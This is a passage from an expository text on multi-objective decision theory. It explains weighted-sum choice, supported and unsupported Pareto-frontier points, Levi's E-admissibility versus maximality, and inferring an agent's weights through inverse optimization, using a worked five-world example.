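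R ranks fairly high on both goals, second on A and third on B. With more goals, the chosen world can rank much lower on each of them.

We can find the limit by counting. If a rival world had a higher score than the chosen world on all k goals, its weighted sum would be higher too, and the agent would have picked the rival. So every rival fails to beat the chosen world on at least one goal, and beats it on at most k − 1. With N rivals, there are at most N(k − 1) cases of a rival beating the chosen world on a goal, out of Nk comparisons. The share of rivals that beat the chosen world, averaged over the goals, is therefore at most

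(k − 1)/k.

For two goals, the limit is 50%. When the agent picks R, one of the four rivals beats it on A (25%) and two beat it on B (50%), for an average of 37.5%. When the agent picks P, no rival beats it on A and all four beat it on B, so the average is 50%. The limit applies only to the average, so the chosen world can still come last on a single goal, as P does on B.

For ten goals the limit is 90%, and the chosen world can reach it on every goal at once. Suppose the chosen world scores 0 on all ten goals, and its rivals fall into ten groups of equal size. Each group scores −10 on a different goal and +1 on the other nine. With equal weights, each rival is worth (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1, so the agent prefers the world with the zeros. But on any one goal, nine of the ten groups score higher than the chosen world. If there are 1,000 rivals, the agent's first choice ranks 901st out of 1,001 on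 every goal.

An observer who tested the ten goals one at a time would find a world in the bottom tenth each time, and would have good reason to think that the agent cared about none of them. The chosen world is best because every rival has one very bad score and it has none. (Leibniz made a related point about the best possible world, whose parts need not each be the best of their kind.)

This case depends on the weights being close to equal. If a goal has weight w, the rivals that do badly on it have a value of (1 − w) − 10w = 1 − 11w, so they beat the chosen world if w is below 1/11. The weights can be less equal if the bad score is worse. If the rivals score −100 instead of −10, the chosen world wins as long as no weight is below 1/101.

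The limit is a worst case, and ordinary cases may be far from it. If 1,000 worlds have independent, normally distributed scores on ten goals, as in Lewis's toy model, and the goals are weighted equally, the best world will typically be about one standard deviation above average on each goal. On average, a little under a quarter of its rivals will beat it on any one goal. It will probably not be the best on any goal, but an observer would notice that it is better than average on most. The share of rivals that beat it on each goal can get close to 90% only if the rivals combine many small advantages with one large disadvantage.

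The argument requires only that the agent prefers a world that is better on every goal, so it also applies to rules that don't add scores, such as the worst-shortfall rule. If the agent maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights, the chosen world is also undominated. Cordone proves this in *Decision Methods and Models* by noting that a world that dominated it would have a higher total. Cordone also shows why the weights have to be positive. If B had zero weight, the agent would be indifferent between P and a world with scores (10, −5), although P dominates that world.

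### The best value at each weight

Each world's value changes steadily as weight moves from B to A. P is worth 10w, R is worth 6 + w, S is worth 7.5 − 4.5w and Q is worth 10 − 10w. If we plot value against w, each of these is a straight line, and the best value the agent can achieve is the highest line at each point. (T is always worth exactly two less than R.)

| Weight on A | P | R | S | Q | Best |
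| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | Q, 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 8 | Q, 8 |
| 4/11 | 3.64 | 6.36 | 5.86 | 6.36 | Q and R, 6.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 5 | R, 6.5 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 4.5 | 3.33 | R and P, 6.67 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6.7 | 4.35 | 3 | P, 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | P, 10 |

The plot of the best value consists of three straight pieces. It falls steeply from 10 to 6.36, rises gently to 6.67 and then rises steeply back to 10, with kinks at 4/11 and 2/3. The slope of each piece is the chosen world's score on A minus its score on B, because any weight that A gains comes from B. That makes the slope −10 for Q, +1 for R and +10 for P. (The low point at 4/11 doesn't mean that an agent with those weights is worse off. Agents with different weights have different value functions, and the heights of the curve don't compare their satisfaction.)

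*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of plot for planning ahead when the weights are not yet known. In one example, a mining company can choose between plans that yield different amounts of several minerals, whose prices change daily and act as the weights. The company can work out in advance which plans are best for at least one possible set of prices, discard the others, and choose among those left once it knows the day's prices. In the five-world example, this method would keep P, R and Q.

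A maximum of straight lines can only bend upwards, so the curve gets steeper, or less steeply downward, at every kink. This reflects a more general fact: raising the weight on a goal never lowers the score that the agent achieves on it. Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2024), in *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals*, prove this for costs, and the proof for scores is just as short. Fix the weight on B at 1 and let the weight on A rise from α₁ to α₂. Let the agent pick x before the rise and y after it. Then

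b(x) + α₁a(x) ≥ b(y) + α₁a(y), and

b(y) + α₂a(y) ≥ b(x) + α₂a(x).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms for B leaves (α₂ − α₁)(a(y) − a(x)) ≥ 0. Since α₂ is greater than α₁, a(y) is at least as great as a(x). The proof holds for a frontier of any shape.

At a kink, two worlds with different scores are equally good. When the weight on A passes 2/3, the best value barely changes, but the agent switches from R to P and its score on B drops from 6 to 0. Fornasier and colleagues show that the best value has a single slope at a given weight if and only if all the best worlds at that weight have the same scores.

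The other two frontiers fit the same pattern. On the quarter circle, the best value is 10√(w² + (1 − w)²), a smooth curve, and the agent's choice never jumps. On the straight line, the best value is the greater of 10w and 10(1 − w), which has one kink, at w = ½, where every world on the frontier ties.

### How often different worlds tie

Ties between worlds with different scores are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that for almost every set of positive weights, all the best worlds have the same scores. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being an exception. The theorem holds for any number of goals and any feasible set, whatever the shape of its frontier.

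With two goals, the exceptions are at most countable, meaning we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This follows from the rule that the score on A never falls as its weight rises. At each exceptional weight the score on A jumps over an interval, and the intervals for different weights don't overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains, and fractions are countable. There can still be infinitely many exceptions. Fornasier and colleagues construct a case with exceptions where the second goal's weight, relative to the first, is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on.

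With three goals, the possible weights form a triangle with a corner for each goal. If the number of worlds is finite, the worlds that are best for some weights divide the triangle between them. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, proves that the weights that make a given world best form a convex region (one without gaps or dents), and that two such regions meet only where the two worlds tie. If the two worlds have different scores, they tie only along a straight border, which has no area. A border contains uncountably many points, so there are now uncountably many exceptional weights, but a random draw would still almost surely miss them.

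The theorem is about scores, and different worlds can have the same scores. Two trains with the same duration, price and convenience are different worlds, but a traveller may be indifferent between them at any weights. There may also be no best world, for example if the agent can get as close as it likes to a + b = 10 without reaching it. Klemenc and Scagliotti show that even then, for almost every set of weights, if the value has an upper limit, any sequence of worlds whose values approach that limit has scores that approach the same point.

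Real weights are not drawn at random, however. People with no reason to favour either of two goals often weight them equally, and on the straight line equal weights are the one exception. Klemenc and Scagliotti note that missing this exceptional weight can matter in computation, because a weighted sum selects the points between the two ends only at that weight.

A unique choice can still be unstable. On the straight line, an agent with a weight of 0.501 on A picks (10, 0), while an agent with a weight of 0.499 picks (0, 10). Each agent has exactly one best world, but their nearly identical priorities lead to opposite outcomes.

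## Undominated worlds that no weights select

S scores 3 on A and 7.5 on B, and no other feasible world is at least as good on both goals, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum never brings S about. An agent that prefers S to R gives up four points of A to gain 1.5 points of B, so it must value a point of A at less than 1.5/4 = 0.375 points of B. An agent that prefers S to Q gives up 2.5 points of B to gain three points of A, so it must value a point of A at more than 2.5/3 ≈ 0.83 points of B, and no trade-off rate meets both conditions.

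If the weights add up to 1, S beats R only if the weight on A is below 3/11 (about 0.27), and it beats Q only if that weight is above 5/11 (about 0.45). S comes closest to winning at a weight of 4/11, where Q and R tie and S is half a point behind them.

A frontier world is *supported* if some weights make it best, and *unsupported* if none do. P, R and Q are supported, but S is not. R and Q are both needed to rule S out. Without Q, S would be best for any weight on A below 3/11. Without R, it would be best for weights on A between 5/11 and 15/29 (about 0.52).

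### The dent in the frontier

Suppose we plot the five worlds as points, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis. Their *convex hull* is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A rubber band stretched around pins at the five points would trace its outline. On the upper right, the outline runs in straight lines from Q to R and from R to P.

For any weights, the highest line of equal value that reaches the hull is a *supporting line*, a line that touches the hull and has every world on it or on one side of it. S lies inside the hull, so no supporting line passes through it. At 3 points of A, the edge from Q to R is at 10 − 3 × 4/7 = 8.29 points of B, and S has only 7.5. Even with 0.79 more points of B, S would only tie with Q and R, and only when the weight on A is 4/11.

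A frontier can consist almost entirely of unsupported worlds. Suppose the agent with ten hours to divide between two projects has increasing returns, so that h hours on a project produce a score of h²/10. Spending all ten hours on one project gives scores of (10, 0) or (0, 10), and spending five on each gives (2.5, 2.5). Every division of the hours is undominated, because more time on one project means less on the other, but only the two extremes are supported.

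### When every frontier world has its weights

S is unsupported because the five worlds leave a dent between Q and R. There are no dents if the set of score combinations that the agent can reach, together with every combination worse than one of them, is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Every frontier world then maximises a weighted sum of the scores with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive.

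The proof uses the supporting line. Let x be a frontier world. The combinations that score higher than x on every goal all lie outside the set, since any inside it would dominate x. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them (or a plane, with three goals). Here the line has to pass through x, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the region of higher scores. Its slope therefore corresponds to non-negative weights, and x is best for those weights. The proof fails for S because any line through S that avoids the region of higher scores has R or Q on the same side as that region.

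The condition holds when the agent can divide its resources as finely as it likes and returns are constant or diminishing, as on the straight line and the quarter circle. It often fails when the agent has to choose from a list.

The theorem allows zero weights, and some frontier worlds are best only when a weight is zero. On the quarter circle, for example, (10, 0) is best only for an agent that gives B no weight. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, considered such worlds anomalous and proposed a definition that excludes them. A frontier world x is *properly efficient* if there is some number M such that whenever another world does better than x on one goal, it does worse on some other goal, and the gain is at most M times that loss. No such M exists for (10, 0), because the ratio of B gained to A lost grows without limit as the other world approaches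 (10, 0) along the quarter circle.

Kuhn and Tucker had already tried to exclude such cases, but Geoffrion showed that their definition missed some. For example, a move of size x might gain x² on one goal and lose x³ on the other. The ratio of gain to loss is then 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

Geoffrion then proved that, for frontiers of any shape, a world that is best for strictly positive weights is properly efficient. If an agent with weights w₁ and w₂ on two goals picks x, a move from x that gains g on goal 1 and loses l on goal 2 can't raise the weighted total, so w₁g ≤ w₂l, and g/l is at most w₂/w₁. Geoffrion also proved the converse for convex problems, where every properly efficient world is best for some strictly positive weights. S shows that the converse needs convexity. S is properly efficient because no move from it gains more than 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 points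 per point lost, but it isn't best for any weights.

If the set of reachable scores is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary), every frontier point is a limit of points that positive weights select, as Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in *Admissible Points of Convex Sets* (1953). On the quarter circle, weights of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 on A select (9.94, 1.10), (9.9995, 0.10) and (9.999995, 0.01), which approach (10, 0) without reaching it. Peleg's *Topological properties of the efficient point set* (1972) gives a new proof and uses the theorem to show that such a frontier can shrink continuously to a single point, so it must be in one piece.

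No sequence of weights approaches S in this way. However finely we vary them, the agent picks Q, R or P.

### Searching a frontier with weights

This is a practical problem for engineers, who often use weights to search for designs rather than to state priorities. They run the same optimisation with many different weights and plot the results, hoping to see the whole frontier before they choose a design.

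Das and Dennis (1997) pointed out in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced solutions, even when the frontier has no dents. Each weight corresponds to one slope of the frontier, so many solutions fall on a sharp bend, where the slope changes quickly, and few fall on a long, nearly straight stretch. In the five-world example, the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 select Q four times, R three times and P four times, and a thousand weights would still select only these three worlds.

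Alfaris's MIT lecture *Multiobjective Optimization (II)* compares methods on a problem with a convex frontier that Das and Dennis had used. Each method produced 17 solutions. The variance of the distances between neighbouring solutions was 266 for weighted sums and 0.23, in the same units, for Das and Dennis's own method, *normal-boundary intersection*. This method draws a line between the two single-goal optima, moves along it in equal steps, and at each step goes straight out to the edge of the feasible set. It can return dominated solutions when the frontier is dented. On a second test problem, it returned one in each of four runs, so the engineer has to filter the results.

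Frontiers with dents also occur in real design problems. *Topology optimisation* is the use of a computer to work out where to put material within a given space, which also determines how many bars and holes a structure has. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, studied why weighted sums, one of the two most common methods in that field, miss some good designs.

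De Weer and colleagues began with three simple trusses, with two, four and eight bars, and looked for designs that were both light and stiff. The problem was convex for each layout alone. But the bars had a minimum thickness, so designs below a certain weight had to use four bars instead of eight, and still lighter ones had to use two. The frontier for all three layouts together had two jumps. When they let the joints move as well, the jumps disappeared, but the layouts still changed abruptly, and the frontier had a kink at each change. A dent forms at such a kink because two curves that each bulge outwards leave a notch where they cross.

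Larger problems showed the same pattern. For a beam fixed at one end and loaded in two directions, 30 evenly spaced weights gave a cluster of designs near a sharp bend in the trade-off curve and a gap where the best layout changed from eight bars to two. For an L-shaped bracket designed for stiffness and low peak stress, 20 weights left a large gap at a dent in the curve, which more weights would not have filled.

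These gaps didn't always make the results much worse. Methods can be compared by the area of the plot that their solutions dominate. For the bracket, weighted sums covered 0.1428 and the best method covered 0.1474, a difference of about 3%. In another experiment, on stiffness under steady and vibrating loads, weighted sums covered the largest area of all. De Weer and colleagues couldn't be sure that they had found the true frontier, because their software finds designs that no small change improves, and a very different design may be better.

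This kind of search can even reach an unsupported design. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (De Weer and Deckers, 2026) notes that a local optimum of a weighted sum can lie in a dent, although the global optimum never does.

### Rules that reach S

The simplest alternative to a weighted sum is to set a minimum for one goal and maximise the other. If the agent requires at least 7 points of B, only S and Q qualify, and the agent chooses S because it has more of A. Any minimum above 6 and up to 7.5 gives the same result.

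Every frontier world can be reached in this way, whatever the frontier's shape. For a frontier world x, suppose the floor for every goal but one is x's own score. Any world that met these floors and scored higher on the remaining goal would dominate x, so none exists. But a floor that is too high, such as 11 on B, rules out every world, and one that is too low has no effect. Ties can also allow a dominated world to be selected. If a world with scores (3, 7.2) were feasible, it would tie with S under a floor of 7, although S dominates it.

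Adding floors can also let a weighted sum find worlds it would otherwise miss. Alfaris describes an adaptive method by Kim and de Weck that runs a weighted sum, looks for large gaps between the solutions, and runs it again inside each gap. Among the five worlds, the weighted sum finds Q and R. If the agent then requires more than 0 on A and more than 6 on B, S is the only world left.

The worst-shortfall rule needs no floor. With shortfalls measured from 10, and a weight of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, it picks S:

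| World | Weighted shortfall on A | Weighted shortfall on B | Larger of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| R | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Q | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| T | 1.25 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Any weight on A between 0.2 and 4/11 gives the same choice. A weighted sum with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 picks Q instead.

We can find weights that select a given world by weighting each goal by 1 divided by the world's shortfall on it. S falls short by 7 on A and 2.5 on B, so the weights are 1/7 and 1/2.5, and both weighted shortfalls equal 1. To beat S under these weights, a world would need a smaller shortfall on both goals, and would therefore dominate S. This method works for every frontier world, provided that we measure shortfalls from a point slightly above the best available scores, so that none of them is zero. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), which describes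 software that turns a planner's requests into settings for rules like these, traces one use of the worst-shortfall rule to Steuer and Choo in 1983. Their procedure shows the decision maker a sample of frontier worlds and uses each choice to narrow the range of weights for the next sample.

An agent that adds weighted scores can also pick S if it first transforms one of them. Suppose it takes the square root of the score on A, because each extra point matters less than the last, and weights √A and B in the ratio 3:2. S is then worth 3 × 1.73 + 2 × 7.5 = 20.2, compared with 20 for Q and 19.9 for R. The square root compresses the high scores on A, which pulls R closer to S and removes the dent.

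Whether a world is supported therefore depends on the scale we use for each goal. Changing the unit of A makes no difference, but stretching some parts of its scale more than others can. Neither change affects which worlds are dominated, because higher scores remain higher.

### Tossing a coin between R and Q

Instead of choosing S, the agent could toss a fair coin and bring about R on heads and Q on tails. The expected score is (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 on A and (6 + 10)/2 = 8 on B, while S scores 3 on A and 7.5 on B. Any lottery between R and Q that gives R a probability between 3/7 and 5/8 also does better than S on both goals in expectation.

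Likewise, for every unsupported world in a finite feasible set, some lottery has a higher expected score on every goal, because the expected scores of all possible lotteries fill the convex hull of the worlds' scores. If the agent can use lotteries and cares about expected scores, its problem is convex and the theorems apply.

Expected scores are the right measure when the agent makes the same choice many times and cares about the totals. Over a hundred rounds, S gives 300 points of A and 750 of B. Fifty rounds of R and fifty of Q give more of both, with 350 points of A and 800 of B. The agent can alternate between R and Q instead of flipping a coin.

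They are also the right thing to count in a single choice if the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. An agent that meets the premises of his theorem never picks S.

But scores often measure only how much of something a world contains. If the agent chooses once and cares about the world it ends up in, it cannot get the average of R and Q. Suppose it needs at least 1 point of A and at least 7 of B. S meets both requirements. Either outcome of the lottery fails, because R has too little B and Q has no A. The agent that values A by its square root has a similar reason to refuse the lottery, since the expected value of √A is 1.32 for the lottery and 1.73 for S.

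### May an undecided agent choose S?

So far, the agent has known its own priorities. The philosopher Isaac Levi asked what an agent may choose when it hasn't settled them. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he imagined an office manager who needs a secretary with two skills, typing and shorthand. One candidate is the best typist and the worst at shorthand, another is the reverse, and a third comes second on both. Levi held that the manager may not hire the third, though she looks like a natural compromise, if no permissible weighting of the two skills ranks her first.

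Levi's later example, in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), is about two politicians who have to agree on a policy. George wants to continue the Iraq War, Tony wants to withdraw immediately, and each ranks a phased withdrawal second. Levi sets the value of each man's best option at 1 and his worst at 0. If phased withdrawal is worth less than 0.5 to both, Levi calls it "second worst". Any weighted average of the two men's values then gives it less than 0.5 and gives at least one of the other options 0.5 or more. Levi concludes that they may choose either extreme but not the compromise.

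S is in the same position among Q, R and S. On A, with R at 1 and Q at 0, S is worth 3/7, or 0.43. On B, with Q at 1 and R at 0, it is worth 1.5/4, or 0.375.

(Levi describes being second worst as necessary and sufficient for exclusion when every weighted average is permissible, but it is only sufficient. If phased withdrawal were worth 0.7 to George and 0.2 to Tony, it wouldn't be second worst by his definition, and yet no weighted average would put it first. The exact test is whether its two values add up to less than 1.)

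Under Levi's criterion, *E-admissibility*, an agent may choose an option only if at least one permissible value function makes it best. The alternative, *maximality*, which Levi attributes to Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley, permits any option unless another available option is better according to every permissible value function. If every weighting of A and B is permissible, maximality allows S but E-admissibility doesn't.

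The best argument for Levi's view is that an undecided agent might eventually settle on any of the permissible weights, and under each of them some other world is better than S. If the agent picks R or Q instead, its choice is best under at least one way of resolving its conflict.

The best argument for Sen's view is that an agent should reject an option only for a better one. Neither R nor Q is better than S by every permissible standard, so an agent that rejects S must take one of them without knowing which is an improvement. Sen argued more generally that an agent with incomplete preferences can still choose sensibly by avoiding options that are worse than another. Buridan's ass, unable to rank two haystacks, could have eaten either.

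Levi's rule also has an odd consequence, which he accepts. It permits the agent to choose S when the only alternative is R, and when the only alternative is Q. When both R and Q are available, it does not permit S, although neither is better than S by every standard. Levi takes this to show that we can't always judge a choice by comparing options two at a time. Maximality permits S in all three cases.

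The coin toss supports Levi's rejection of S only if the lottery between R and Q is available and expected scores count. The lottery is then better than S by every weighting, so maximality rejects S too. The two rules disagree about S when the lottery isn't available or the agent has no reason to care about expected scores.

Levi also relies on lotteries to show that the permissible value functions are weighted averages. He requires these functions to preserve every comparison on which George and Tony agree, including comparisons between lotteries, and only weighted averages do that, for much the same reason that Harsanyi's premises lead to a weighted sum. If the agent has to respect only the agreed comparisons between outcomes that are certain, other functions become permissible too. One is the worst-shortfall rule with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and a small weighted sum to break ties. It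 makes S best, so S passes Levi's own test. His case against S is therefore strong for an agent whose scores are utilities, but much weaker for an agent that will live with one outcome and has no settled attitude to lotteries over its goals.

### Undecided weights and unknown probabilities

The same dispute arises about beliefs. Suppose R, S and Q are bets on the weather. R pays 7 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, S pays 3 or 7.5, and Q pays 0 or 10. The probability of rain replaces the weight on A, and the expected payoffs are the same sums as before. If the agent has no idea how likely rain is, Levi forbids S, because no probability of rain makes it the best bet. Walley's maximality allows S, because neither R nor Q has a higher expected payoff than S at every probability.

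George and Tony's disagreement is of this kind. They agree about how good each possible consequence would be, but Tony has become more pessimistic about the chances of success. Levi thinks the same rule should govern both cases because neither probability judgements nor value judgements are true or false. That also rules out resolving the disagreement by assigning probabilities to the rival views. An agent that gave George's probabilities a 60% chance of being right and Tony's 40% could average them into a single set of probabilities, but it would then have made up its mind, and the point was to describe an agent that hasn't.

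Even people who accept E-admissibility disagree about which views an undecided agent should consider. Levi wants every weighted average of two permissible probability functions to be permissible too, and calls this keeping an open mind. Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish don't require it. Suppose an agent is torn between caring only about A and caring only about B. If those two views are the only permissible ones, it may choose P or Q but not R. If every mixture of the two is also permissible, it may choose R as well. It may not choose S in either case.

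The parallel between values and beliefs is less neat when people disagree about both. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that no true average of two people's expected utilities can then preserve everything they agree on. Levi replied that the two should also consider mixed views, which combine one person's probabilities with the other's values, making four views instead of two.

Under maximality, an undecided agent may choose S only if its range of permissible weights on A extends from below 0.27, where S beats R, to above 0.45, where S beats Q. An agent that has narrowed the weight to between 0.3 and 0.4 may not choose S under either rule, because R and Q both beat S throughout that range.

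## Working back from one observed world to the weights

Suppose an observer sees the agent bring about R and wants to know how it weighs A against B. If the agent maximises a weighted sum and picked the best world open to it, the observer can find the possible weights in four steps.

1. List the agent's goals and score every world on them.
2. Establish what else the agent could have brought about.
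3. For each rival world, write an inequality stating that the observed world's weighted sum is at least as great as the rival's.
4. Find the weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

These weights form the *weight set* of the observed world. *Inverse Optimization*, a survey by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), calls it the "inverse-feasible set", and Cordone calls it the world's "support".

If w is the weight on A and 1 − w the weight on B, R is worth 6 + w. The four rivals give four inequalities:

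| Rival | Inequality | Weight on A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 6 + w ≥ 10w | at most 2/3 |
| S | 6 + w ≥ 7.5 − 4.5w | at least 3/11 |
| Q | 6 + w ≥ 10 − 10w | at least 4/11 |
| T | 6 + w ≥ 4 + w | any |

The weight set of R is therefore the range from 4/11 to 2/3 found earlier. The same calculation gives a weight of at least 2/3 for P and at most 4/11 for Q. S and T have empty weight sets, since no weights put either of them first.

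Only P and Q limit the range of weights for R, so an observer who doesn't know about S or T gets the same range. An observer who overlooks P gets a range from 4/11 to 1, which is wider but still contains the agent's real weight. Including a world that the agent couldn't have chosen is a worse mistake, because it can exclude the real weight. For example, if the observer wrongly believes that a world with scores (9, 4) was available, the range shrinks to between 4/11 and 1/2.

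By contrast, an unnecessary goal on the list only makes the answer vaguer, because the agent may give it no weight, but a missing goal can make the answer wrong. Suppose R also scores 10 on a third goal, C, and the other worlds score 0 on it. An agent with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 on A, B and C values R at 7.5 and P at 7, so it picks R. Its weight on A is seven times its weight on B, but an observer who left out C would conclude that the weight on A is at most twice the weight on B.

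Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020) note that researchers who infer an agent's costs usually assume that they know its constraints fully. In their own study, they treat the costs as known and infer the constraints.

### What an extreme choice shows

An agent that chooses P, the best world for A, may still care about B. It would choose P even if it gave B up to a third of the total weight, because no other world in the table offers enough B to make up for the A it would lose.

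So far we have assumed that no weight is negative. Without that assumption, P doesn't even show whether the agent wants more of B or less. P also fits an agent with a weight of 1 on A and −1 on B, which values P at 10 and R at 1.

R is more informative in this respect, because only an agent that wants more of both A and B would choose it. If B were worth nothing, the agent would have preferred P, and if A were worth nothing, it would have preferred Q. If either weight were negative, at least one of P, Q and T would be better than R. So a compromise can show that an agent has two goals, even though an extreme choice from a short list can't show that it has only one.

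On the quarter circle, an observer with perfect measurements could infer more about the weights, because only an agent that gives B no weight picks exactly (10, 0). But if the observer measures scores to the nearest whole number, (10, 0) fits any weight on A above about 0.95.

### From a range to a probability

To say which weights in the weight set are more likely, the observer also needs a *prior*, a judgement of how likely each weight was before the choice. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of w between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under this prior, the agent's choice rules out the weights outside the weight set and leaves those inside equally likely.

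| Observed world | Weight set | Probability beforehand | Average weight on A afterwards | Probability afterwards that A outweighs B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2/3 to 1 | 33% | 0.83 | 100% |
| R | 4/11 to 2/3 | 30% | 0.52 | 55% |
| Q | 0 to 4/11 | 36% | 0.18 | 0% |

S and T had no chance of appearing. An observer who sees one of them has to revise an assumption, because no posterior exists.

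A uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact weight, including w = 1, so it can't represent a suspicion that the agent cares only about A. Suppose the observer instead starts with a 50% probability that the agent cares only about A and spreads the other 50% evenly over the mixtures. An agent that cares only about A always picks P, while a randomly drawn mixture picks P a third of the time. Seeing P therefore triples the odds that the agent cares only about A, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. A starting probability of 1% would rise to about 3%.

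The uniform prior is also not fully neutral, because it depends on the units. If we measure A in units a tenth the size, as before, and treat all the new weights as equally likely, observing R implies a new weight on A between 2/37 and 1/6. Equal weights in the old units correspond to a new weight of 1/11, and two thirds of the new range lies above that. So the probability that A outweighs B, in the old units, rises from 55% to 67%, though the observer has learned nothing new. The weight set doesn't have this problem, since a change of units only relabels it.

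Ramachandran and Amir apply the same reasoning to agents that take many actions over time. They combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over what the expert might have been pursuing.

### When there are too many rivals to list

Writing one inequality per rival soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent has to connect ten towns with nine cables, and the possible routes differ in cost and environmental damage. There are 100 million possible networks, but the observer doesn't have to compare the chosen one with all of them, because a network is best for given weights if no swap of one cable for another improves it. Each of the 36 unused routes could replace at most nine cables, so 324 inequalities are enough.

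Chan and colleagues describe the same development in the research. Early papers compared the observed solution with every alternative, so they were limited to problems with finitely many alternatives. Later papers instead used conditions that hold at the best solution.

For a smooth frontier, the condition is that no small step is an improvement. Suppose the agent with ten hours to divide between two projects, and diminishing returns on both, brings about (8, 6) on the quarter circle. It spends 6.4 hours on A and 3.6 on B. At that point, extra time on A adds points at a rate of 5/8 per hour, while taking time from B loses points at a rate of 5/6 per hour. If the agent is doing the best it can, the gain and the loss have equal value:

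w × 5/8 = (1 − w) × 5/6

This gives back the 4:3 ratio that led to (8, 6) earlier, or a weight of 4/7 on A.

We can also read the ratio of the weights from the frontier's direction. At (8, 6), a small step along the quarter circle trades A for B at a rate of three units to four, and the agent must be indifferent to such a step. Its weights are therefore in the ratio four to three. If we draw them as an arrow that goes four units in the direction of A and three in the direction of B, the arrow is perpendicular to the step. In general, the arrow of weights is perpendicular to the frontier at the observed world.

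The general version is called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let f₁, …, fₙ be the goals, and write each limit on what the agent can do as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. At the best world x,

w₁∇f₁(x) + … + wₙ∇fₙ(x) = λ₁∇g₁(x) + … + λₘ∇gₘ(x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the *gradient*, an arrow that points in the direction in which a function rises fastest and whose length is the rate of increase. No λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero unless the agent is up against limit i. The left side gives the direction in which the agent would like to move, and the limits that hold it back block movement in that direction. Usually we know the weights and look for x, but in the inverse problem we already know x, so the conditions are linear equations in the unknown weights and multipliers, which are easy to solve.

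Chan and Lee (2017), in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*, work through a small example. The agent picks a point (x₁, x₂) on or inside a circle of radius 1 around (2, 2) and tries to minimize two objectives, 4x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 4x₂². If it picks the point on the circle closest to the origin, about (1.29, 1.29), the equations hold when the two weights are equal. If it picks (1.7, 1.3), inside the circle, they hold only when both weights are zero, because that point isn't on the frontier.

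The KKT conditions test only small steps, which is enough when the goals have no increasing returns and the feasible set has no dents. Otherwise, a world can satisfy the conditions without being the best one available. On the frontier with increasing returns, for example, the slope at (2.5, 2.5) is −1, so equal weights satisfy the conditions there, but (2.5, 2.5) is the worst world on that frontier for an agent with equal weights.

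### Smooth points, corners and flat stretches

How much the observer learns depends on where the chosen world lies. Suppose the agent can reach every point on the straight lines from Q to R and from R to P, as well as everything below them. The frontier now has a corner at R.

At a corner, many arrows count as perpendicular. The arrow perpendicular to the edge from Q to R has the ratio 4:7, the one perpendicular to the edge from R to P has the ratio 2:1, and any arrow between the two satisfies the KKT conditions. These ratios correspond to weights of 4/11 and 2/3. The weight set is therefore the same as for the list of five worlds, and the observer learns nothing new about an agent that picks R by adding the points along the edges.

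Now suppose the agent picks (8.5, 3), halfway between R and P. The edge has only one perpendicular direction, so the weight on A must be exactly 2/3. This is more precise than the range for R, but an agent with that weight is indifferent between all the worlds from R to P, so the weight doesn't explain why it picked the one in the middle.

| Observed world | Position | Weight on A | Is it the only best world for those weights? |
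| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 6) on the quarter circle | Smooth curve | 4/7 | Yes |
| R (7, 6) | Corner | 4/11 to 2/3 | Yes, except at the two ends |
| (8.5, 3) | Flat stretch | 2/3 | No |

Weights drawn at random almost never lead to a tie, and Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026) prove in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* that when the frontier consists of flat pieces, the single best choice under such weights is almost surely a corner. A world in the middle of a flat stretch is therefore also evidence that the agent isn't maximising a weighted sum, unless there is some reason for it to have exactly the weights that make the whole stretch tie. An agent that minimises squared shortfalls, for example, can have good reason to choose such a world.

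Ahmadi and colleagues also show that, at a corner, seeing the agent repeat the same choice from the same options doesn't narrow the range of possible weights. If it picks R a hundred times, the weight on A can still be anything from 4/11 to 2/3.

### The same world under different rules

All these weights assume a weighted sum. Suppose the agent on the quarter circle instead maximises the product a^w × b^(1−w). The logarithm of the product is w log a + (1 − w) log b, so a little more A is worth w/a and a little more B is worth (1 − w)/b. On the quarter circle these values have to be in the ratio a:b, which gives

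w/(1 − w) = a²/b²

At (8, 6) the ratio is 64:36, and the weight on A is 0.64. The weighted sum gave 4/7, or 0.57. Other rules give other answers for the same world:

| Rule | Weight on A implied by (8, 6) |
| --- | --- |
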